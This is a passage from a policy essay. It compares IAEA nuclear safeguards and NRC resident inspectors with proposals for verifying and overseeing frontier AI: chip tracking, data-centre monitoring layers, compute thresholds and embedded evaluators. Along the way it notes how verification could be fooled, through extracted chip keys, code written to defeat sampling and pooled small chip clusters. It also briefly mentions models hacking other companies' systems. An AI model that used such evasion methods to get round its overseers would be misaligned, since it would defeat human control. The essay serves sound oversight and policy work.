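Leaks are a more serious worry. Spies would want a government file describing every frontier developer's plans and security. According to AI Frontiers, a staff member at the US Department of Government Efficiency accidentally exposed access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Companies have leaks too, and a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023. Still, a government should ask only for information it will use. Testers need to know when a model will be ready, but they don't need a detailed account of how the developer protects its computers.

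Developers' strongest objection is to giving notice of every small update. They adjust their models constantly, and a regulator with a few dozen staff could not read a report on each adjustment. But if developers have to report only the changes they consider important, officials will miss the ones whose importance the developer has underestimated, as OpenAI did with a GPT-4o update. A sensible compromise would require developers to give notice of new training runs and major changes, and to keep a log of smaller updates with the test results and any objections from testers. Officials could read the log when something went wrong.

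Notice before training would not have revealed the cryptographic weaknesses, because nobody had found them yet. To learn of them, governments would need developers to report important findings during internal testing. Geo News reports that the NSA is now considering a requirement that it get a first look at any significant AI-assisted discovery in code-breaking. The NSA's proposals also include security clearances for people in the industry who do sensitive cryptography work. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

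Altman supports giving the government the final word on such research. Soghoian thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will continue the work: "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while by some estimates Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Another said some foreign cryptographers could lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

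These are mostly objections to stopping or classifying the research, but a company can report a finding and keep working. Who receives the report matters more. The NSA protects American systems but also breaks other people's codes, so it may sometimes prefer to leave a weakness unfixed. I would also send the report to NIST, because it sets the civilian standards that would have to change. Either agency could then check the mathematics. But if a company reported nothing, neither could tell whether its researchers had found nothing or had decided not to report a finding.

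## Nuclear material: how international inspectors check a declaration

Nuclear inspectors also have to interpret an absence of reports. A government that declares most of its uranium and plutonium and hides the rest may submit paperwork as neat as that of a government that declares everything. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has spent more than half a century learning to tell the difference. Its checks, called safeguards, are inspections in the strict sense because officials enter the building and make their own measurements.

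The legal basis for these inspections is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. The five countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 do not have to accept these checks, but each has a voluntary agreement with the agency. The IAEA deals with governments, which are responsible for the companies that run the plants.

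### Comparing the books with the stock

A government first gives the IAEA the design of each nuclear facility and an account of the material inside. Inspectors compare the building with the drawings and look for differences, such as a pipe that is not on the plan. The comparison shows them where material enters and leaves, and where somebody could remove it.

Under the original rules, a government normally had to send the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived there. Under the current version, it must send the first details as soon as it decides to build. Iran stopped following the current version in 2021. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement that does not follow the current version.

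Each plant keeps accounts much as a shop does. The opening stock, plus everything received, minus everything shipped, gives the amount that should be there. From time to time the operator counts what is actually there, and inspectors check the count by weighing containers, measuring their radiation and sending small samples to a laboratory.

Inspectors rarely have time to measure everything, so they choose containers at random. Suppose a store declares 200 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each, but somebody has emptied four. An inspector who checks 50 containers has about a 69% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones, and checking 100 raises the chance to about 94%. A thief could instead take a little from every container, so inspectors also measure some containers very precisely.

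To decide how many containers to check, inspectors need to know how much missing material would matter. The IAEA's answer is the significant quantity, the approximate amount from which somebody might be able to make a nuclear bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. (Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction, and uranium counts as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235.)

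These amounts are debatable. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, less than the IAEA's 8 kg, although the IAEA's figure allows for losses during manufacture. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that in 1977 the agency's advisers proposed numerical detection goals as provisional guidelines, not requirements. Inspectors can still use these amounts to plan their work, and different people weighing the same plutonium will get roughly the same result.

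The IAEA also sets a timeliness goal for how quickly inspectors should notice that a significant quantity is missing. The goal reflects how long a government would need to turn the material into a weapon. It is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready to use, three months if the material is still inside used reactor fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing.

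Inspectors put seals on containers and cameras in storage areas so that they do not have to remeasure everything each month. If a seal is intact and the recordings show nobody touching the container, the last measurement still holds. The IAEA calls this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, inspectors may have to measure the material again.

### Material unaccounted for

The method works best when the material comes in separate items, such as the fuel assemblies at a power station. It is much harder to apply at a reprocessing plant, which dissolves used fuel in acid and extracts the plutonium. Inspectors there have to measure liquids as they move through the plant. Some plutonium sticks to the pipes, some leaves in the waste, and every instrument is slightly inaccurate.

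The books therefore never match the stock exactly. Inspectors call the difference "material unaccounted for":

*Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock*

Suppose a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of Japan's Rokkasho plant, and its measurements have an error of 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. If somebody stole 8 kg, the books might show 70 kg missing or a surplus.

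Inspectors also have to avoid accusing honest operators. Suppose they want a 95% chance of detecting a theft and will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the 80 kg is one standard deviation, the usual measure of random error, the loss would have to reach about 3.3 times that for them to detect it that reliably. That is roughly 260 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure.

A large discrepancy can also arise without any loss of material. In 2005 the Sellafield site in Britain could not account for 29.6 kg of plutonium, nearly four significant quantities. Britain's Atomic Energy Authority said the figure was within international standards for measurement accuracy and that there was no evidence of a real loss.

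When a discrepancy looks too big, inspectors repeat measurements, recheck the records for clerical errors, and ask the operator to look for material stuck in the equipment. These steps don't always explain the discrepancy. In 1969, staff at an American plant looking for more than 40 kg of missing plutonium flushed out its vessels and drains and recovered less than a tenth of it.

At large plants, inspectors can draw up the accounts more often. If they do so every month, the plant in the example handles about 670 kg between checks, and the 1% error falls to less than 7 kg. This makes a sudden theft much easier to spot, but someone who takes a little each week is still hard to catch, especially if the instruments always err in the same direction. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and sensors in the pipes, and at the biggest plants they may stay on site whenever the plant is running.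 A thief would have to evade these measures as well as falsify the accounts.

Critics doubt that this is enough. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion* recounts that in 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued that technical and political obstacles prevented the IAEA from meeting its goals at large plutonium plants. The Nuclear Proliferation Prevention Project's *New Study* (2014) concluded that the agency still could not be confident of detecting in time the removal of enough material for many bombs. The project had a reason to stress this weakness, since it wanted governments to stop the spread of such plants, but the arithmetic is hard to dispute, and better cameras do not change it. The critics' case is strongest for the few plants that handle plutonium or uranium in bulk, and much weaker for ordinary power stations.

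### What the government did not declare

All these methods test whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the listed material is there. They do much less to show that the declaration is complete. Inspectors can account for all the material at a declared plant and still not know about a second plant that the government has kept secret.

Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly checked its declared material without finding anything wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting for years, but they had gone only to the places Iraq had declared. The agency could in principle ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed a reason to suspect something,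 much as the European AI Office needs to know what to ask a developer.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, whose standard text its board approved in May 1997. A country that accepts it has to report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, uranium mining, and the manufacture and export of specialised equipment. Inspectors can also visit places where the government has declared no nuclear material, sometimes at two hours' notice. The extra reports make a secret programme harder to hide, because they cover raw materials and equipment it would need.

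Inspectors also look for physical evidence of undeclared work. They wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, which can find uranium particles too small to see. The proportion of uranium-235 in a particle shows whether somebody has enriched the uranium. The IAEA (2025) reported finding man-made uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, even though Iran had tried to clean them up. Satellite images help inspectors notice new buildings, digging or traffic, and decide which sites to ask to visit.

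The Additional Protocol is voluntary and was in force in 144 countries at the end of 2025. Even in those countries, inspectors may need years to become confident that a government has hidden nothing.

The agency reports separately on correctness and on completeness, which is harder to establish. In its statement for 2024 (reprinted by Energy Jobline, 2025), it concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 countries. In another 61, it could vouch only for the declared material because it had not finished looking for undeclared activities. It could also vouch only for declared material in 31 countries that had a comprehensive agreement but no Additional Protocol.

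### The cost of checking the world

The IAEA does all this with a fairly small organisation. It reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 countries and carried out more than 3,000 checks on the ground at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That averages a little over two checks per location. Inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

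In recent years the agency has employed fewer than 300 inspectors and spent somewhat more than €150 million a year from its regular budget on safeguards, roughly twice what Britain spends on its AI Security Institute. The IAEA complained in a brochure from about 2021 that funding had not kept pace with demand, and the amount of material under safeguards has continued to grow.

The small staff can cover so many places partly because governments and plant operators do most of the measuring and bookkeeping. Inspectors check a sample and monitor the rest with seals and cameras. But they need regular access for this to work, as the agency has found in Iran.

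### How inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. After that, IAEA inspectors could not visit the workshops that make centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium), and the agency no longer knew how many centrifuges Iran had. Inspectors could still visit the declared enrichment plants and measure what they produced.

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board of 35 governments found that Iran had broken its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States bombed three of them on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors from Iran.

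Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that diplomats think the new plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, which was among the targets. In November 2026, seventeen months after Iran declared the plant, the IAEA still did not know exactly where it was or whether it held nuclear material.

The greater worry is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The IAEA explained in June 2026 that Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on the day of the first attack. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of this, and the agency estimated the rest from information Iran had supplied and the plants' past operating records. At 60%, the stock would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Most bomb designs would need uranium enriched to about 90%, but most of the work of enriching it to that level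 is already done by the time it reaches 60%.

Under the timeliness goal, inspectors should check such material every month. The check was overdue by the end of July 2025, as the IAEA (2026) reminded Iran, and it was still overdue in December 2026.

Inspectors did return for a time. In November 2025, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the board that they had visited many of the undamaged facilities since an agreement in Cairo that September (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution asking for reports on Iran's uranium stock. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and inspections stopped.

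Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September 2026. Its working reactor uses low-enriched Russian fuel, so visits there reveal nothing about the missing stock. Three of Iran's 22 declared nuclear facilities are at Bushehr. In June, the IAEA had no access to the other 19 and no information from Iran about their condition. (The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes Bushehr as the only site inspected since June 2025, but Grossi had told the board about visits to other sites.)

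Satellite images have filled only a small part of the gap. Early in 2026, the IAEA noticed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored some of its highly enriched uranium. The images showed vehicles but not what they were carrying. It asked to inspect the site, and Iran again refused.

If Iran let the inspectors in tomorrow, they would first have to find the uranium and measure it again. If they found only 400 kg, they would struggle to tell whether the bombing had buried the rest or somebody had taken it away.

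Iran told the IAEA in November that talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the US president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites, the Associated Press reports. It also said that the IAEA must keep its information confidential, after the United States offered up to $20 million for information about the nuclear programme. The IAEA maintains that no circumstances entitle Iran to suspend its safeguards agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at the board's meeting on 19 November, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). Ten days later, Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack until the IAEA condemned the strikes, according to *Iran’s nuclear chief* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster PressTV.

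Iran's refusal helps the government if it has something to hide, but its worry about security has some basis, because a detailed account of where a country keeps its uranium would help anyone planning to bomb it. AI developers have a similar but less serious worry about leaks.

The IAEA cannot force its way into a site, fine a government or close a plant. Its board can report a country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions, but Iran has kept inspectors out despite several Security Council resolutions. The agency can also refuse to vouch for a country, as it has with Iran. It has published a list of what it no longer knows there, starting from verified figures for what Iran had before. Outsiders could say much less about the models inside an AI company that stopped answering questions.

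### Why the method suits uranium and plutonium

The inspectors' work depends on bomb material being scarce. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, so a government has to enrich it, and plutonium hardly occurs in nature. Making enough of either for a bomb takes specialised plants, which are expensive and difficult to hide. Inspectors can therefore concentrate on about 1,300 locations instead of searching whole countries.

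The material is also countable, because its mass is conserved. If somebody takes 8 kg of plutonium from a store, the store has 8 kg less, even if the instruments are too crude to show it. Anyone who wants another 8 kg has to produce it or steal it. By contrast, copying an AI model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector checking for losses would find nothing missing.

Uranium and plutonium also leave traces. They give off radiation, and processing them leaves particles that are hard to remove completely, as inspections in Iran showed. The danger from a given amount of material is also stable. Physicists may disagree about whether a bomb needs 6 kg of plutonium or 8, but 1 kg won't become far more dangerous after inspectors have measured it. An AI model, however, can gain abilities after its developer has finished testing it, when someone finds a better way to prompt it. The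 chips used to train models are more like uranium because they are scarce and hard to make, and several proposals for an AI equivalent of nuclear safeguards would count chips instead of models.

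## Applying nuclear inspection to AI: counting computing power and placing inspectors on site

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became popular in 2023, when OpenAI's leaders wrote that efforts to build superintelligence would probably need an international body that could inspect them. The case for such a body rests on five premises:

1. Nobody can build a frontier model without an input that is scarce and hard to make.
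2. Inspectors can count that input.
3. The amount a developer uses shows roughly how dangerous the resulting model could be.
4. The input sits in places that inspectors know about or can find.
5. Governments will let the inspectors in.

Uranium and plutonium fit these premises fairly well, although a government can still refuse access, as Iran has. Most proposals for inspecting AI involve counting the specialised chips that developers use to train models.

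### Chips are easier to track than models

Training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce AI chips, and only a few factories can make the best ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes using this narrow supply chain to track the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, which may be hard to spot. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

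Inspectors could start counting chips at once, without new technology, by visiting data centres and putting up cameras to check that no chips leave. A less intrusive method would have each chip report its own location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 km of the server. The chip would prove its identity with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another machine answer in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better protection against tampering before this method would work.

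Inspectors also need to know where chips go after the sale. At congressional hearings in December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, denied having known of any diversion of Nvidia chips to China through the customer Megaspeed. Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed him on his earlier statement to Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips Nvidia shipped there, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford report in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

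Model weights are much harder to track because they are files. The published weights of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, take up about 700 gigabytes and fit on a portable drive. Sixteen of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips have enough memory to run it. An inspector who found an illegal copy of a model could delete it but would not know how many others existed. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside one data centre and monitoring that building closely. Inspectors could then monitor a model more like plutonium in a store, as long as no copy had leaked.

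No treaty gives international inspectors a right to enter data centres, and governments and companies would worry about inspectors stealing models or trade secrets. Much verification research is therefore about checking what chips are doing without revealing the code, the data or the model.

### How a verifier would check a data centre

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most detailed plan. It divides verification much as the IAEA does. Inspectors first check that a country has truthfully declared how it uses its chips and that those uses comply with the rules. They then look for undeclared uses, either hidden jobs in a known data centre or work in an unreported one. The plan has six layers of evidence. Each could in principle be enough to verify compliance on its own, so a cheat would have to defeat all six.

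| Layer | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chip records traces of its own work for confidential analysis | Untrusted suppliers and unsolved technical problems; owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
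| Physical sensors | Meters estimate how much computing took place, and secure machines repeat samples of the declared work | Needs new sensors and computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy agencies gather their own evidence | Other countries cannot easily check it |

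The sensor method resembles nuclear accounting. The operator keeps a register of every job its chips have done. Inspectors repeat a sample of the jobs, estimate the site's total computing from its power use, and compare that total with the register to find how much computing time is unexplained. The site passes if that time is too short for a forbidden training run.

Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a high estimate for an H100. In 90 days the site could perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. If the rules banned any run above 10²⁴ operations, a run just over that limit would take about 1.3% of the chips' time, so inspectors would have to account for nearly 99% of that time to rule one out. At a site ten times as large, the hidden run would take 0.13%. Inspectors face the same difficulty at large plutonium plants, where a small percentage error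 in measuring the material can conceal enough for a bomb.

A register of computing jobs can be far more exact than a measurement of plutonium dissolved in acid. But a program can give slightly different results from one run to the next, and a dishonest operator could write code designed to fool the sampling. Inspectors would also need to repeat the jobs on a computer that both countries trust not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

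They see more promise in limiting the connections between chips. An operator might link 128 chips to one another with fast connections but give the group only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still send answers to users, because text contains little data, but it could not efficiently join a large training run, in which chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data. To check the limit, inspectors would need to see the wiring but not the code.

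Most of this equipment does not exist yet. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the great majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, though they thought one monitoring device for existing chips might take less than two years. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every obstacle they identified, but they expect that determined governments could get around the technical layers until research is much further along. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start soonest. Baker and colleagues also warn that monitoring devices could leak secrets or concentrate power, especially if the same device could switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

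Verification can show that a developer followed a rule, but not that the rule is useful. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even if inspectors proved a developer had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, somebody would still have to work out whether that limit kept anyone safe.

### The draft treaty of November 2025

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes specific limits on computing power. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, perhaps for decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips,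 worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored sites.

The cap on chips helps enforce the cap on operations, because a single small group of chips could not break the ban quickly. At the generous speed used above, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. A hundred such groups working together could reach 10²⁴ operations in a week if the links between them were fast enough, so the coalition would also search for hidden chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections.

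These limits are far below the amount of computation used to train current models. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model. People could keep using existing models but could not train new ones on that scale. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because, they say, nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

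A limit on operations would not stop models from improving, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research, and this is where it differs most from nuclear safeguards. The IAEA doesn't try to stop physicists from discovering better ways to enrich uranium. AI inspectors would have to rely mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to find out whether anyone had worked on a forbidden idea.

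Scher and colleagues think the agreement would work if governments adopted it today, but they concede that the political will to do so does not exist and that better training methods could later weaken the agreement.

### Training compute as a substitute for the significant quantity

Existing laws set higher thresholds than the draft treaty and use them to decide which developers have extra duties. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10²⁶. These thresholds serve part of the purpose that 8 kg of plutonium serves for the IAEA, because officials can use them to decide where to concentrate. Compute is also a convenient measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do.

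But the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability keeps falling. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that efficiency gains reduce it by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. If plutonium behaved this way, the significant quantity would fall from 8 kg to about 220 grams in two years, and inspectors would have to track amounts that had previously been too small to matter.

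The number of chips needed falls just as sharply. With chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, a developer would need about 13,000 of them for 90 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. Two years later, about 360 chips could do the equivalent work in the same time. Baker and colleagues designed their system to oversee thousands of chips running for months, so by then a developer could reproduce the model on a smaller scale than it was meant to cover.

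This calculation probably overstates what a small developer could do. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In a hypothetical example, one technique makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ operations but only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰. Someone with 360 chips may therefore benefit less from two years of research than the average suggests. However, a small developer can save compute by training its model on a stronger model's answers (distillation).

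Computing power is already becoming a less reliable measure of capability, even at the frontier. Kaplan confirmed in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models stayed below 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. On LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure bad news for treaties based on compute. One proposal, Plan A, had assumed that companies could safely publish better algorithms because governments would be monitoring every group of chips large enough to exploit them.

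Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵, its co-founder Sam McCandlish said in remarks reported by IT之家. He said the company had treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that relying on that figure alone had left the Hugging Face break-in outside the rules. The recommendation is a little easier to trust because McCandlish expects it to affect Anthropic more than most developers, since the company believes it trains its models more efficiently than they do.

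At the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, however, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for only about 15 months of progress. Legislators could avoid reopening the question by writing an automatic yearly cut into the law. But each cut would cover more developers, including some whose models are harmless, and a regulator with a few dozen staff would soon have too many companies to watch. A threshold meant to catch only the leading companies could fall more slowly if those companies kept making their training runs larger, but Kaplan's figures suggest they may not.

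OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss instead. Developers would agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Loss reflects improvements from better algorithms as well as from more chips, so a limit based on it would not become less effective over time as a compute limit does. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have very different abilities when released to the public.

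McCandlish would have regulators consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as compute. That is sensible, but there is no agreed way to measure the first two. Compute is still a good trigger for oversight, because governments can require developers who exceed a threshold to notify them and answer questions. Officials should not treat compute below the threshold as evidence that a model is safe.

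### Inspectors who stay on site

Inspection of American nuclear power stations is another model for AI, and it depends less on counting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the reactors, began posting inspectors permanently at power stations in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. It normally keeps at least two inspectors at each of the more than 50 operating sites, so the basic programme needs somewhat more than 100 people.

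These resident inspectors walk through the plant, watch operators test safety equipment, sit in on meetings and read the plant's own fault reports. Once they have passed the usual identity and safety checks, federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn their colleagues that an inspector has arrived. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices help with technical questions. The commission can order a plant to shut down, and it has generally limited how long an inspector may stay at one plant, to stop them growing too close to the people they inspect.

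The programme has come under pressure to cost less. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, Congress told the NRC to look for ways to make its inspections more efficient. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to revise its oversight of reactors to reduce unnecessary burdens. An AI inspectorate would probably face similar demands after a few years without a disaster.

Inspectors on site can still miss a problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about 15 cm of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over years while resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission worked at the plant. The commission's own review found that it had failed to connect the warning signs available to it. The plant's operator later accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly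 misled the commission, and agreed to pay $28 million.

Resident inspectors can also check a reactor against its licence, which lists the pumps and generators that must work and how long the plant may run without them. An inspector who finds a broken pump can look up what has to happen next. Nobody has written a comparable document for a frontier model.

### Putting evaluators inside AI companies

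The SAFE AI Act would bring something similar to AI companies. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, published an outline on 19 November 2026. Sara Jacobs, one of the Democrats, complained in a statement from her office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), that companies write their own rules while their models "hack other companies' systems". The Republican, Celeste Maloy, said the bill would bring in outsiders to check the companies' work.

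Hashim and colleagues consider the later discussion draft to be the strongest of three frontier AI bills before Congress. Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a specified amount of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The rival MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would leave the testing to independent organisations.

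The tests before internal use matter most here because none of the laws described earlier gives officials a reliable way to learn what a developer's unreleased models are doing. If OpenAI's staff had noticed the attack on RubyGems, an evaluator who attended the company's internal meetings might have heard about it months before the public did.

Most of the bill would not take effect until 18 months after it passed, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would start almost at once. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about fifteenfold in 18 months. Hiring and training evaluators takes time, but the government could start before the rest of the law took effect.

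In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called on developers to admit outside evaluators on site with "employee-like access", which is close to what the NRC's rules require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) makes these evaluators one of five principles for legislation. The others are risk assessments, testing and auditing, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control, and measures to slow the frontier as a whole. Under the plan, the government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

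Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. It says it plans to bring them in from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor how much of the company's research is done by AI. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, these evaluators have much of the access of a resident inspector but are not backed by a regulator that can act on what they find.

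### Capture, secrecy and staff

The obvious worry is that companies will control the people meant to check them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September essay, Karpf (2026) asks whether the AI industry should regulate itself at all. Karpf notes that Amodei's company is winning the race Amodei wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that David Sacks, the White House adviser, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture".

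According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October relied on independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay these evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results, but an evaluator who hopes for another contract may still hesitate to write a harsh report. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now, and thinks the company's business interests motivated it.

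Amodei defends acting voluntarily by arguing that good practice spreads. Job candidates who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety measure tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in it. This may help evaluators become common, but does little for their independence. The NRC handles that problem better, because reactor owners pay most of its budget through compulsory fees but the commission hires the inspectors and sets their pay. Congress could fund AI evaluators in the same way.

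Secrecy is harder to deal with. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether its findings depended on evidence that Anthropic redacted, and it used that right in its October assessment. The public therefore knows that important evidence is missing but cannot judge it. Anthropic said the redacted information could help other developers move faster. A government evaluator could report everything to the regulator and publish a shorter version, so that at least someone outside the company would have the full report.

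An evaluator stationed at an AI company would learn secrets that are valuable to its rivals. Rotating evaluators between companies would keep them from growing too friendly with their hosts, but they would arrive at each new company knowing the previous one's secrets. The NRC has less of this problem because power stations gain little from hiding safety methods from one another. Longer postings and a temporary ban on working for competitors afterwards might be a reasonable compromise.

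Qualified evaluators are also in short supply. A few companies build nearly all the frontier models in the United States, so an AI inspectorate would have far fewer sites to cover than the NRC, but each evaluator would need skills for which those companies pay very high salaries. Not every evaluator has to be an outstanding researcher, though. Resident inspectors at nuclear power stations do not design reactors, and they call in specialists when needed. A competent evaluator could check whether a company ran the tests it promised and whether managers overruled a safety team, then refer technical questions to CAISI's testers. CAISI would need much more than its current $10 million a year to answer them.

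### What the inspectors would count

Evaluators would still need a standard for judging how dangerous an AI model is. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing federal examiners inside the leading companies, modeled on the oversight of nuclear plants and large banks. It acknowledges that nuclear facilities fall into hazard categories, each with its own required protections, whereas AI has no "common measuring stick". Under this plan, government scientists and security agencies would publish a scale for AI within six months, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. That deadline looks optimistic, since NIST will still be collecting comments in February 2027 on how to measure how much AI increases what people can do, which is only one part of the problem.

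Critics of the nuclear analogy can point out that an inspector can estimate an enrichment plant's capacity by counting its centrifuges. Enrichment work is measured in separative work units. Turning natural uranium into one significant quantity of weapons-grade material takes a little over 5,000 units, and Iran's oldest type of centrifuge provides roughly one a year. An inspector who counts 5,000 of these machines therefore knows that the plant could make nearly one bomb's worth a year.

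An inspector in a data centre can use the number of chips, their speed and the time available to calculate the largest number of operations the site could have performed. But nobody knows how to convert that number into a model's ability to break into networks or design a virus, and any rough conversion that works now will be wrong within a year.

Governments manage some other dangers without a physical unit to count. Laboratories follow biosafety levels, which experts set for work with a germ based on how it spreads, how ill it makes people and whether a treatment exists. Defenders of the analogy can argue that experts could grade AI models similarly. A new model would be harder to grade because it has no history of use, and users may discover abilities that the experts missed. Doctors have usually seen what a germ does to people before anyone grades it, and its nature seldom changes much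 from year to year.

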